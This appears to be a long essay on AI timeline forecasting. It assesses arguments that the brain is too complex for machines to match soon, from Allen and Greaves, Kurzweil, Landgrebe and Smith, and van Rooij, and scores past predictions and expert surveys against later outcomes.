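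Critics of the retrospective argue that rough estimates work when each input is off by only a little. Five inputs that are each off by a factor of about two will typically give an answer off by a factor of about five. But the critics say this does not excuse a method that can produce a number dominated by nematodes, and they think that number should have cast doubt on the others. They also argue that the kind of new design Yudkowsky predicted arrived in 2024, when companies began training models to use much more computation on each answer. By their estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had increased it a hundredfold, and progress continued anyway.

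That change was real, and a forecast based on training compute doesn't account for it. But Cotra's error can be explained without it, because correcting the growth factors alone moves the date by twenty years. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against the twelve orders of magnitude. The corrected date still depends on that distance being right, which nobody can check until general AI exists.

Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of AI.

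### Forecasts that leave out the brain

Dettmers has become more pessimistic since 2015. In comments between his two essays, he wrote that silicon could never approach the brain's density of computation, because the chips would overheat, and that hardware might improve by two more orders of magnitude at most. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he no longer bases his case on counting what neurons do. He argues instead that computation is physical: a growing share of a chip's work is moving data to where it is processed, each further gain takes far more resources than the last, and graphics processors will not improve meaningfully. He expected AI scaling to continue for perhaps one or two more years.

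This is a better argument than the one from 2015, because it concerns the machines that people build. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast with Dettmers, Dan Fu of Together AI replied that developers leave much of their hardware's capacity unused. Limits on a single chip also do not stop companies from buying more chips or finding better algorithms, which together account for most of the growth in Epoch's figures. Dettmers does not deny that current AI is useful. A month after the essay appeared, he described building a coding agent in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026).

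The best-known forecast of late 2026 also leaves out the brain. It comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2021 that size and training time were the key variables for AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from how much AI is already speeding up AI research. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

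They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would certainly count as general AI. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on a short run of recent data, much of it about one company.

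Others moved their dates in the same month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, noted that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and found many sceptics.

The people who set the new dates had earlier set dates that were too late. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate now implied.

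## Arguments that the brain is too complex for general AI, 2010 to 2026

Forecasters who now expect general AI within a few years mostly extrapolate from trends in what AI can do. Other writers think those trends cannot lead to general AI, or at least not for a very long time, because the brain is too complex for anyone to understand, model or imitate from examples.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an essay in MIT Technology Review disputing Ray Kurzweil's forecast that the "singularity", the point at which ever-smarter machines surpass all human abilities, would arrive by 2045. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they thought it would be "a very long time coming", though they did not call it impossible.

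Kurzweil had reasoned from the exponential growth of computing. Allen and Greaves answered that hardware is not enough, because nobody can write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They argued that progress gets harder as scientists learn more about a natural system, because they typically need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They added that insights in fields such as neuroscience and cancer research come suddenly and unpredictably, so progress does not follow a smooth curve.

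AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sorts the argument by three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Even a good scan of a brain would not show how its parts behave, a difficulty that people simulating worms ran into. AI research looked far from producing an equivalent, and they expected the complexity brake to slow it too. In a passage Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted a computer's identical transistors with the brain's structures, each shaped by evolution for a particular job.

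The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated how long it would take to understand a visual cortex if that required considering every way of sorting its neurons into interacting groups. Three neurons can be sorted in 5 ways, and ten in 115,975. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports his estimate that the 2 million neurons of a visual cortex would take about 10 million years, even if computers keep improving at the pace of Moore's law. Koch's estimate has the same weakness as Levinthal's count of protein shapes. It rules out checking every combination, but neuroscientists can skip most of them because each neuron connects directly to only a small fraction of the others.

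The brake is a fair description of brain research, as the slow progress on the worm suggests. The claim that AI software requires that research is doubtful. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest a year after the essay, before anyone had explained how the brain recognises objects. The forecast is harder to judge because "a very long time" has no deadline. AI Impacts concluded that the essay's main claims had too little support to be evaluated, since the essay did not measure how fast either brain science or AI was moving.

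### A million lines of code

Kurzweil already had an answer to arguments from the brain's intricacy. Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, wrote that the design of the brain is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself, because the design has to fit in the genome. In August 2010 a press report of one of his talks gave the sum. The human genome has three billion base pairs, each worth two bits:

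$$3\times10^{9}\times2=6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}=750\ \text{million bytes}$$

Kurzweil rounded the size of the genome to 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so he thought it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, which is 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* he estimated that an adult brain's wiring alone takes a million times as much information to describe as the genome contains. He explained that the genome sets up processes that start out partly random and then organise themselves as the person interacts with the world.

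The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, objected that the genome is not the program, because cells build a brain by signalling to one another and to their surroundings, and the DNA sequence does not specify those interactions. His example was RHEB, a brain protein 184 amino acids long, which Kurzweil's method would shrink to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not work out its function from the sequence, so they had to change one protein at a time and measure the effect on the others. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a processor and announces how little information it takes to create all the operating systems and games that run on it.

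Both men had a point. Leave aside wiring details that differ at random between people, since people with different wiring can all learn to talk. The shortest computer description of a typical adult brain is then no longer than

$$K_{\text{genome}}+K_{\text{cell}}+K_{\text{experience}}$$

where the terms are the lengths of the compressed genome, of a program that simulates how a fertilised egg reads it, and of a record of what the growing person takes in. Kurzweil counted only the first term. The second might be fairly short, because the basic laws of chemistry are, but simulating every molecule of a growing body is far beyond any computer. The third is enormous, but engineers can supply something like it by training a machine on text and pictures.

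The small genome is therefore a reasonable reply to the claim that general AI needs trillions of lines of handwritten code, and Kurzweil said in his answer to Myers that this was all he had meant by it. But the genome's size can't be used to predict when general AI will arrive, because even a short program can be very hard to find, and there are about 10^60,000,000 different files of 25 million bytes.

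Kurzweil used exponential growth to predict that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles around 2030. Myers complained that Kurzweil had not measured how much scientists knew, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning. The essay by Allen and Greaves lacked these measurements too. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to put an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. In 2020 AlphaFold2 solved most of the folding problem, which Myers had listed as an essential first step, but a protein's shape is not a full account of what it does.

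### Building without understanding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that understanding the brain fully might take centuries and that this hardly matters for AI. His essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* starts with an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 by a process like natural selection. The circuit did a job that seems impossible with just 37 logic gates, used its parts in strange ways, and ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes expects evolved brains to be full of such tricks.

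He also cites a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have its complete wiring map and have studied it for decades, but still cannot fully explain how it works. What it does is simple, however. It produces a rhythm, and a programmer who needs a rhythm can write

$$x(t)=\sin(2\pi f t)$$

where *f* is the number of beats per second. Byrnes infers that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write a program to do the same, however baffling the circuit.

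Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to find than those of a 100-neuron worm, because researchers know which human abilities they want to reproduce, such as holding a conversation or inventing things. With the worm, they can't easily tell whether a detail is an accident or helps in a situation that arises once in five generations. Byrnes is less confident about the brainstem, where instincts may have no tidy explanation. He also admits that his optimism about general AI is partly a gut feeling that many better-informed people do not share.

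The rhythm is a convenient example, because few useful functions fit on one line of code. Nobody managed to write a program by hand that recognises dogs, for instance. Engineers used training instead, which required even less understanding than Byrnes assumes.

### An argument for "never"

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a much stronger claim from their earlier book, that general AI is mathematically impossible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

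1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce the full range of intelligent behaviour.

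Faster hardware would not help, since the missing ingredient is the model. Landgrebe and Smith support the third step with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin, and each toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But over time a single player's wealth changes by a typical factor of

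$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

a round. After 100 rounds the average over all possible players is about 130 times the starting sum, while the typical player has lost more than 99% of it.

Similarly, a machine learning model's average error on its training examples is a good guide to its future errors if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that break this condition, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on future cases.

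They consider two theoretical replies. The first is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. They answer that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and that it assumes a fixed function. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. They agree that the brain is wholly physical, but say that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of some 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could obtain.

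These answers are fair, but the main argument moves from "no guarantee of success" to "certain failure". In the coin game, a player who stakes only a quarter of his wealth each round multiplies his wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and so gains about 0.6% a round over time. A simple program can find that strategy even though the game is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are far less regular than this game. The theory does not settle how well a machine can cope with those systems, which is a question for experiment.

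City traffic is a good test of this argument, since it changes constantly and drivers have to respond to other people. Waymo's driverless cars handle it with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They still stop for remote help, which Landgrebe and Smith could cite. But their argument covers all organisms and all of inanimate nature, so it doesn't explain how a machine can drive the many miles between stops.

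They are right to distrust many benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised answers raise scores, which supports the view that benchmarks overstate what the machines can do, but tests that reject correct programs lower them.

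Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks do not prove their thesis. They predict that constantly renewed tests, with material kept out of training, will show that machines fail at anything new. The protein contest CASP already meets nearly those conditions, and AlphaFold2 did very well in it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that proteins, unlike conversations, obey fixed physical laws. But that would mean that failing on new material is not a general weakness of machines that learn, and they would have to narrow their prediction before anyone could test it.

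### A proof about learning from people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue from formal hardness. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

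$$\Pr\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here *A*(*s*) is what the program does in situation *s*, *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do there, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. If a person might do 2 of 100 possible things, random guessing scores 2%, and Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin ε. The margin may shrink as the length *n* of the situation's description grows, though not too quickly. Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time.

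The proof that this modest task is intractable works by contradiction:

1. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved the hardness of another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver gets examples of questions and answers, with a promise that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
2. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance.
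3. They could then test the learned program on fresh examples. If it beat guessing, the first case would hold, and if not, the second.
4. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result (assuming, as most researchers do, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution).

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" and will differ from people in a vast number of situations. They expect readers to object that chatbots already seem human, and answer that the resemblance disappears under rigorous tests.

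Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, but Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour. The method might succeed there and still fail on Hirahara's examples, in which case there is no contradiction. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves.

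He showed that if "human behaviour" in the proof is replaced with "labels for ImageNet photographs", the same steps prove that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, which machines have done since 2012. The steps would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be saved by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, and that human behaviour therefore includes the hard cases too. People's working memory is small, and they may only ever use algorithms close to known ones. Including what they write on the paper in the data may also make learning easier, while leaving it out makes the task artificial, like predicting a coded message without the key. He claims to show only that the proof of infeasibility fails, not that human-like AI is feasible.

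His objection seems correct. Ngo and Marks added the same kind of proviso to their own proof about proteins. There is also direct evidence that machines can learn some human behaviour. AlphaGo's first network guessed strong players' moves correctly about a hundred times as often as random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in small, fixed worlds such as board games. But they extend their conclusion to language, and language models predict what people will write next far better than chance. Their theorem holds for arbitrary data, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

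### Kokotajlo's test

In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo replies to a family of such arguments. Their proponents claim that the brain has some property X that is important to how it works, and that engineers cannot reproduce X and evolution took a long time to produce it, so powerful AI must be far away. Kokotajlo answers that the brain would look just as complex even if a bigger, simpler network were enough for powerful AI.

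Besides the cost of carrying and feeding a bigger brain, he gives several reasons for this:

- A longer childhood would give the brain more to learn from, but it would also give the animal more time to die young. Evolution therefore builds in instincts.
- Evolution is already trying out millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it finds intricate shortcuts at little extra cost.
- A blank-slate brain might be very capable and have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to give it the right motives, which adds nothing to its abilities.

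According to Kokotajlo, an argument from property X therefore has to show that powerful AI probably needs X, and that engineers will not work out how to supply it fairly soon after they have enough of the key variables, which he takes to be network size and training time. He thinks the second claim is harder to show than people assume. Engineers can search for designs much more efficiently than evolution does, and they can borrow ideas from biology. More computing power also makes a workable design easier to find. Similarly, an engine a hundred times more powerful would have let much cruder aircraft designs fly, though it would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work.

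The complexity brake fails the first part of this test, since engineers have built a great deal without understanding the brain. Landgrebe and Smith's property, the ability to handle unfamiliar situations, clearly passes the first part. They and their opponents disagree about whether it passes the second.

### Learning from little experience

Kokotajlo applied the test to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. By that test, it is a bad argument to say only that people learn from much less data than machines do. Aeroplanes use far more energy than birds, and a bird that used as much would die, but aeroplanes are still useful.

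His better argument was that transformative AI would have to run companies, lead armies or design new chips, and there is much less data for these jobs than for call-centre work or truck driving. A system that needed a lot of examples to learn would make many expensive mistakes in such jobs, and the world might change before it had learned enough. He thought this could take a long time to fix, because researchers had already tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Larger networks learn more efficiently, but on the trend he sketched they would still be less efficient than people after growing several hundredfold or more. Searching for a better design the way evolution did might take too much computing.

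Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up the premises to be plausible and thought some of them were false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally good argument from birds' energy efficiency or their control in flight. Aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency, and engineers soon worked out how to control them.

Flight is a single case, and Kokotajlo grants that it is only weak evidence about AI. The evidence from engine power also has gaps. Fusion power suggests the opposite lesson. Physicists know from stars that fusion works, and they have long known which temperatures and pressures matter, but building a power station has taken much longer than the optimists expected. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which may mean that it is harder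 to reach. Even if Kokotajlo is right that complexity is almost no guide to when general AI will arrive, that alone is no reason to expect it soon.

As of late 2026, the data-efficiency argument was still right that machines learn from far more data than people do. The models that converse well were trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears. It is less clear that general AI has to close this gap, because machines can pool their experience. Waymo's fleet has more than 300 million driverless miles to learn from, or about 500 lifetimes of driving if a person drives 600,000 miles.

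Nobody can pool 500 lifetimes of experience running a particular company. But METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research, which is about as open-ended as the jobs on Kokotajlo's list. Machines can therefore contribute a good deal to such jobs without learning as efficiently as a person. People were still directing the research, though, so machines may need that efficiency to do such jobs alone.

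## How often such arguments were right

The table lists 19 claims that a task was too complex for machines to do soon, or ever. The last column shows which step of the argument failed. The table omits Newcomb's case against flight because that case rested mostly on physics.

| Year | Claim | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | New York Times: flying machines must develop as slowly as birds, or slower | 1 to 10 million years | 69 days later | Necessity for muscles and flapping, delay for balance |
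| 1960 | Bar-Hillel: no fully automatic translation of high quality | "Foreseeable future" | 2018 at the earliest | Delay |
| 1964 | Bar-Hillel: no machine will beat the world chess champion | Never | 1997 | Necessity |
| 1965 | Dreyfus: digital computers can manage little of chess or Go | None | Chess 1997, Go 2016 | Necessity for chess, delay for Go |
| 1969 | Pierce: a machine that types any speech is far away | None | 2016–17, telephone calls only | Necessity |
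| From 1969 | Many biologists: a protein has too many possible shapes to predict the right one | None | 2020 | Necessity |
| 1990s | David Levy: no Go program at champion level for decades | About 2035 | 2016 | Delay |
| 1997 | Hut: the same | Perhaps a century | 2016 | Delay |
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane: nobody can program a left turn across traffic | None | 2020 | Delay |
| 2007 | DiCarlo and Cox: machine vision will arrive along with an understanding of the brain's method | None | 2012–20, photographs only | Necessity |
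| 2009 | Markram's critics: no simulated human brain within ten years | 2019 | No such simulation | None |
| 2010 | Fortner: speech recognition has reached a dead end | None | 2016–17, telephone calls only | Necessity |
| 2011 | Allen and Greaves: no singularity by 2045 | 2045 | Open | – |
| 2012 | Karpathy: understanding a funny photograph is "very, very far" away | None | 2023, on a similar picture | Delay |
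| 2015 | Dettmers: computers will not match the brain this century, or only late in it | After 2080 | Open | – |
| 2018 | Brooks: no driverless taxis throughout a major US city | Before 2032 | 2024 | Delay |
| 2024 | van Rooij and colleagues: no human-like AI | Next few decades | Open | – |
| 2025 | Brooks: robot hands will stay far behind human ones | Beyond 2036 | Open | – |
| 2026 | Landgrebe and Smith: no general AI | Never | Open | – |

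Fourteen of the claims have an outcome, and in 13 of those a machine did the task. The complexity step never failed, since birds, proteins and speech are as intricate as the critics thought. Of the 13 cases, the necessity step failed in five and the delay step in six. In the other two, the 1903 editorial and Dreyfus's paper, both steps failed, each for part of the task.

The forecasts did better than the arguments behind them. Four of the 13 gave a date and one was "never", and all five were wrong. Of the eight with no deadline, the four oldest held for at least 32 years, which most people would accept as "not soon", and the rest held for at most 16. Forecasts may be failing sooner than they used to, but the table makes the change look bigger than it is. A claim from 2010 that takes forty years to refute is still open, so only the quick refutations of recent claims show up.

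### Why 13 out of 14 is not a failure rate

People mostly quote old predictions that turned out wrong. Suppose that in 1960, 100 people each named something machines would not do within 30 years, and 80 of them were right. If later writers quote half of the wrong predictions and one in twenty of the right ones, they will quote ten wrong predictions and four right ones. It will then seem that 71% of the sceptics were wrong, when only 20% were. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The choice of tasks also makes sceptics look wrong more often than they were. Someone who doubted in 1970 that robots would soon do the housework would have been right for half a century, but people have no famous machine to remind them of that prediction.

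The table therefore can't show how often complexity arguments fail. It is better evidence about *how* they fail, because a preference for quoting mistakes does not obviously favour any one kind.

The count also depends on the test of success. Three of the outcomes apply "only" to telephone calls or photographs, and counting them as open would cut the 13 to 10. Researchers also change the test between surveys. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, a task counted as "feasible" when a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a task had to be "achieved and made public". A task that interests nobody could meet the 2016 test for years without meeting the 2019 one.

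### Experts and outsiders

A larger collection of predictions reduces, but doesn't remove, the problem of relying on famous quotations. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012 that two researchers had found online. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI. Over a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates varied about as much as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years respectively when dates after 2100 were left out.

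Armstrong and colleagues expected this from earlier research on expert judgement. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, they soon learn whether they were right, and they can divide the problem into parts. People predicting when human-level AI will arrive have almost none of these advantages. Armstrong and colleagues therefore trust an explicit model more than the judgement of the expert who built it.

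Predictions can be sorted into four types: dates, scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans, and claims about the problems facing a whole approach. A complexity argument starts as a claim about a problem, such as a computer's trouble with ambiguous words. It becomes a prediction about dates when someone adds "so not soon". The critic may have good evidence for the problem, but the claim about timing usually rests on judgement alone.

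They also separate goals that steady work can reach from goals that need a new idea. Their example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and they ask how anyone could predict when it would be solved.

"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" concludes that Dreyfus was often right in 1965, and "right for the right reasons", although he was an outsider who pushed his conclusions too far. It contrasts him with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. They were leading experts with a sensible, detailed plan, but they badly underestimated the work, so anyone choosing between the two by credentials would have chosen wrongly.

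Armstrong and colleagues are generous in crediting Dreyfus with seeing in 1965 that decent chess programs were a long way off, since one beat him two years later. Anyone who answered "no" to every question about AI's next decade at the time of his forecast would also have scored well, but that habit can't predict when the answer will change. Dreyfus's account of ambiguity and of Go was more useful than his pessimism because it identified what the programs lacked.

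### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Surveys avoid selective quotation because researchers record every answer before anyone knows the outcome. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. The table gives the median predicted wait for some of these tasks. The outcomes up to 2023 are from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

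| Task | Expected wait from 2016 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 3 years | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 years | Not by 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 7.8 years | 2022 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 8.2 years | 2021 |
| Write a good school history essay | 9.6 years | 2023 |
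| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they have had | 17.6 years | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 years | By 2026 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 43.4 years | Mostly, by 2026 |

The researchers answered the Go question weeks after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, which is why the question limits how much the program can practise. Their answers depended heavily on the wording. Grace's team asked some of them for the year when the odds would be even, and their median answer was 8.5 years. The published figure of 17.6 years also includes answers from people who were asked for the probability for fixed years. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to such answers and combining them requires judgement calls.

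The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. The researchers expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it matched the best undergraduates in the Putnam contest. By late 2026, AI had solved research problems much harder than any in that contest. The theorem-proving task also required AI to choose what to prove, which is harder to check. Moravec had warned in 1988 that physical skills would be harder for machines than intellectual ones, yet the researchers ranked these tasks roughly by how hard people find them.

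Levermore (2023) scored all 32 forecasts in February 2023. By his count, the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. He calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability given to task *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if AI achieved it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore concluded that they did fairly well, because shifting all their dates by a factor of 1.5 in either direction made the score worse.

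A simpler comparison is less flattering. Nine tasks out of 32 is 28%, and a forecaster who gave every task that same 28% chance would have scored

$$\frac{10}{32}(1-0.28)^2+\frac{22}{32}(0.28)^2\approx0.22$$

So the researchers knew roughly how many tasks AI would master but had little idea which ones. Levermore judges them more favorably because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks raised the score to 0.31. But shuffling also penalizes confident forecasts that land on the wrong task, so a flat 28% forecast is the fairer comparison. His rounding probably made the researchers look slightly worse than they were.

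Grace's team repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counts nine tasks that AI achieved sooner than the new median forecast and none that it achieved later. The researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but Alexander's judges agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and could do five tasks that the researchers had put four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that many people answer with a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. In the six years from 2016 to 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later.

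Forecasts for general AI changed little at first. In 2016 the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. A year later it was 2047, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. But when the 2023 question was about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116. An opinion that moves 69 years when one word changes can't be well founded. The next survey, from 2024, is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

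### Misses in both directions

Optimists have missed just as badly. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Markram said a brain could be built in ten years, and Musk promised a million robotaxis in 2020, but neither happened on time. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an anonymous timeline, lists 23 people whose dated forecasts about AI failed, all but one of them because they were too optimistic. One of the 23 is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

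That lopsided count does not show that optimists are usually the ones who are wrong, because a prediction of "not soon" has no deadline, so it is harder to prove wrong than one of "by 2020".

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments, estimated the chance of various events. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, expecting clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so their pessimism about AI was not part of a general pessimism about technology.

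A later panel of experts made a similar mistake about a set of hard programming problems. Their median forecast was that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue.

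In the 2022 tournament, the typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly. The result is still a reason to prefer a measured trend to an impression that a problem is hard.

### How far a remark should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance (all probabilities here are invented) that machines will do some task within ten years. An expert then says that the task is immensely complex and that nobody understands how living systems do it.

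Experts make such remarks even when success is close. DiCarlo and colleagues called the brain's way of recognising objects "little-understood" eight months before AlexNet won its contest. So let the chance of hearing the remark be 80% if success is near and 90% if it is far off. The new odds are

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.80}{0.90}\approx0.38$$

which is a probability of 28%. The remark has moved the forecast by two percentage points.

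Now suppose the forecaster learns instead that scores on a good test of the task have hardly improved for five years. Let the chance of such a stall be 20% if success is near and 60% if it is not:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.20}{0.60}\approx0.14$$

The probability falls to 12.5%, a much bigger change, because a stall is much less common when success is near.

Fortner had evidence of this kind in 2010, when he wrote that the accuracy of speech recognition had been flat since 2001. Machines matched professional transcribers on telephone calls six years later. An event with a 12.5% chance does happen sometimes, but speech was not the only such case. The best scores on the hardest proteins stayed below 40 for more than twenty years, then reached 87 within four. If stalls often come just before a breakthrough, 20% is too low. Raising it to 40% brings the final probability up to 22%, so the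 stall moves the forecast by eight points instead of 17.5. (People also remember these stalls because they ended, so 40% may be too high.)

A plateau may come from the limits of the methods rather than the task, as Fortner's did, so a forecaster who finds a stalled trend can check whether a different method is improving on related tasks. A forecaster who checked in 2010, though, would have found little, because neural networks had not yet won the ImageNet contest.

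### Questions for a new complexity argument

The two steps that failed in the table suggest four questions to ask when someone says that a task is too complex for machines.

1. Is the goal to match a function or to copy a mechanism? Markram's critics were right partly because he wanted to copy a brain, so no shortcut would have counted. If only the result matters, the critic still has to show that the complexity is needed.
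2. Is the complexity necessary or incidental? The Wrights needed a bird's balance but not its feathers. One way to find out is to look for a machine, or a person with a handicap, that does part of the job without the feature. The woman with numb fingertips who still lit a match is evidence of this kind about touch. Kokotajlo's test for arguments about the brain starts from the same question.
3. Can a machine learn the necessary part from data that exist, or that someone could collect? Records of Go games and ordinary text supplied what Levy and Bar-Hillel thought people would have to write down. Recordings of what hands feel are much scarcer.
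4. Is there a key variable, and how fast is it growing? Levy's forecast for chess was good because he extrapolated the growth of search. A forecaster also needs to know how much of the variable is enough, and whether anything else is missing. Langley had ample engine power and no way to control his machine.

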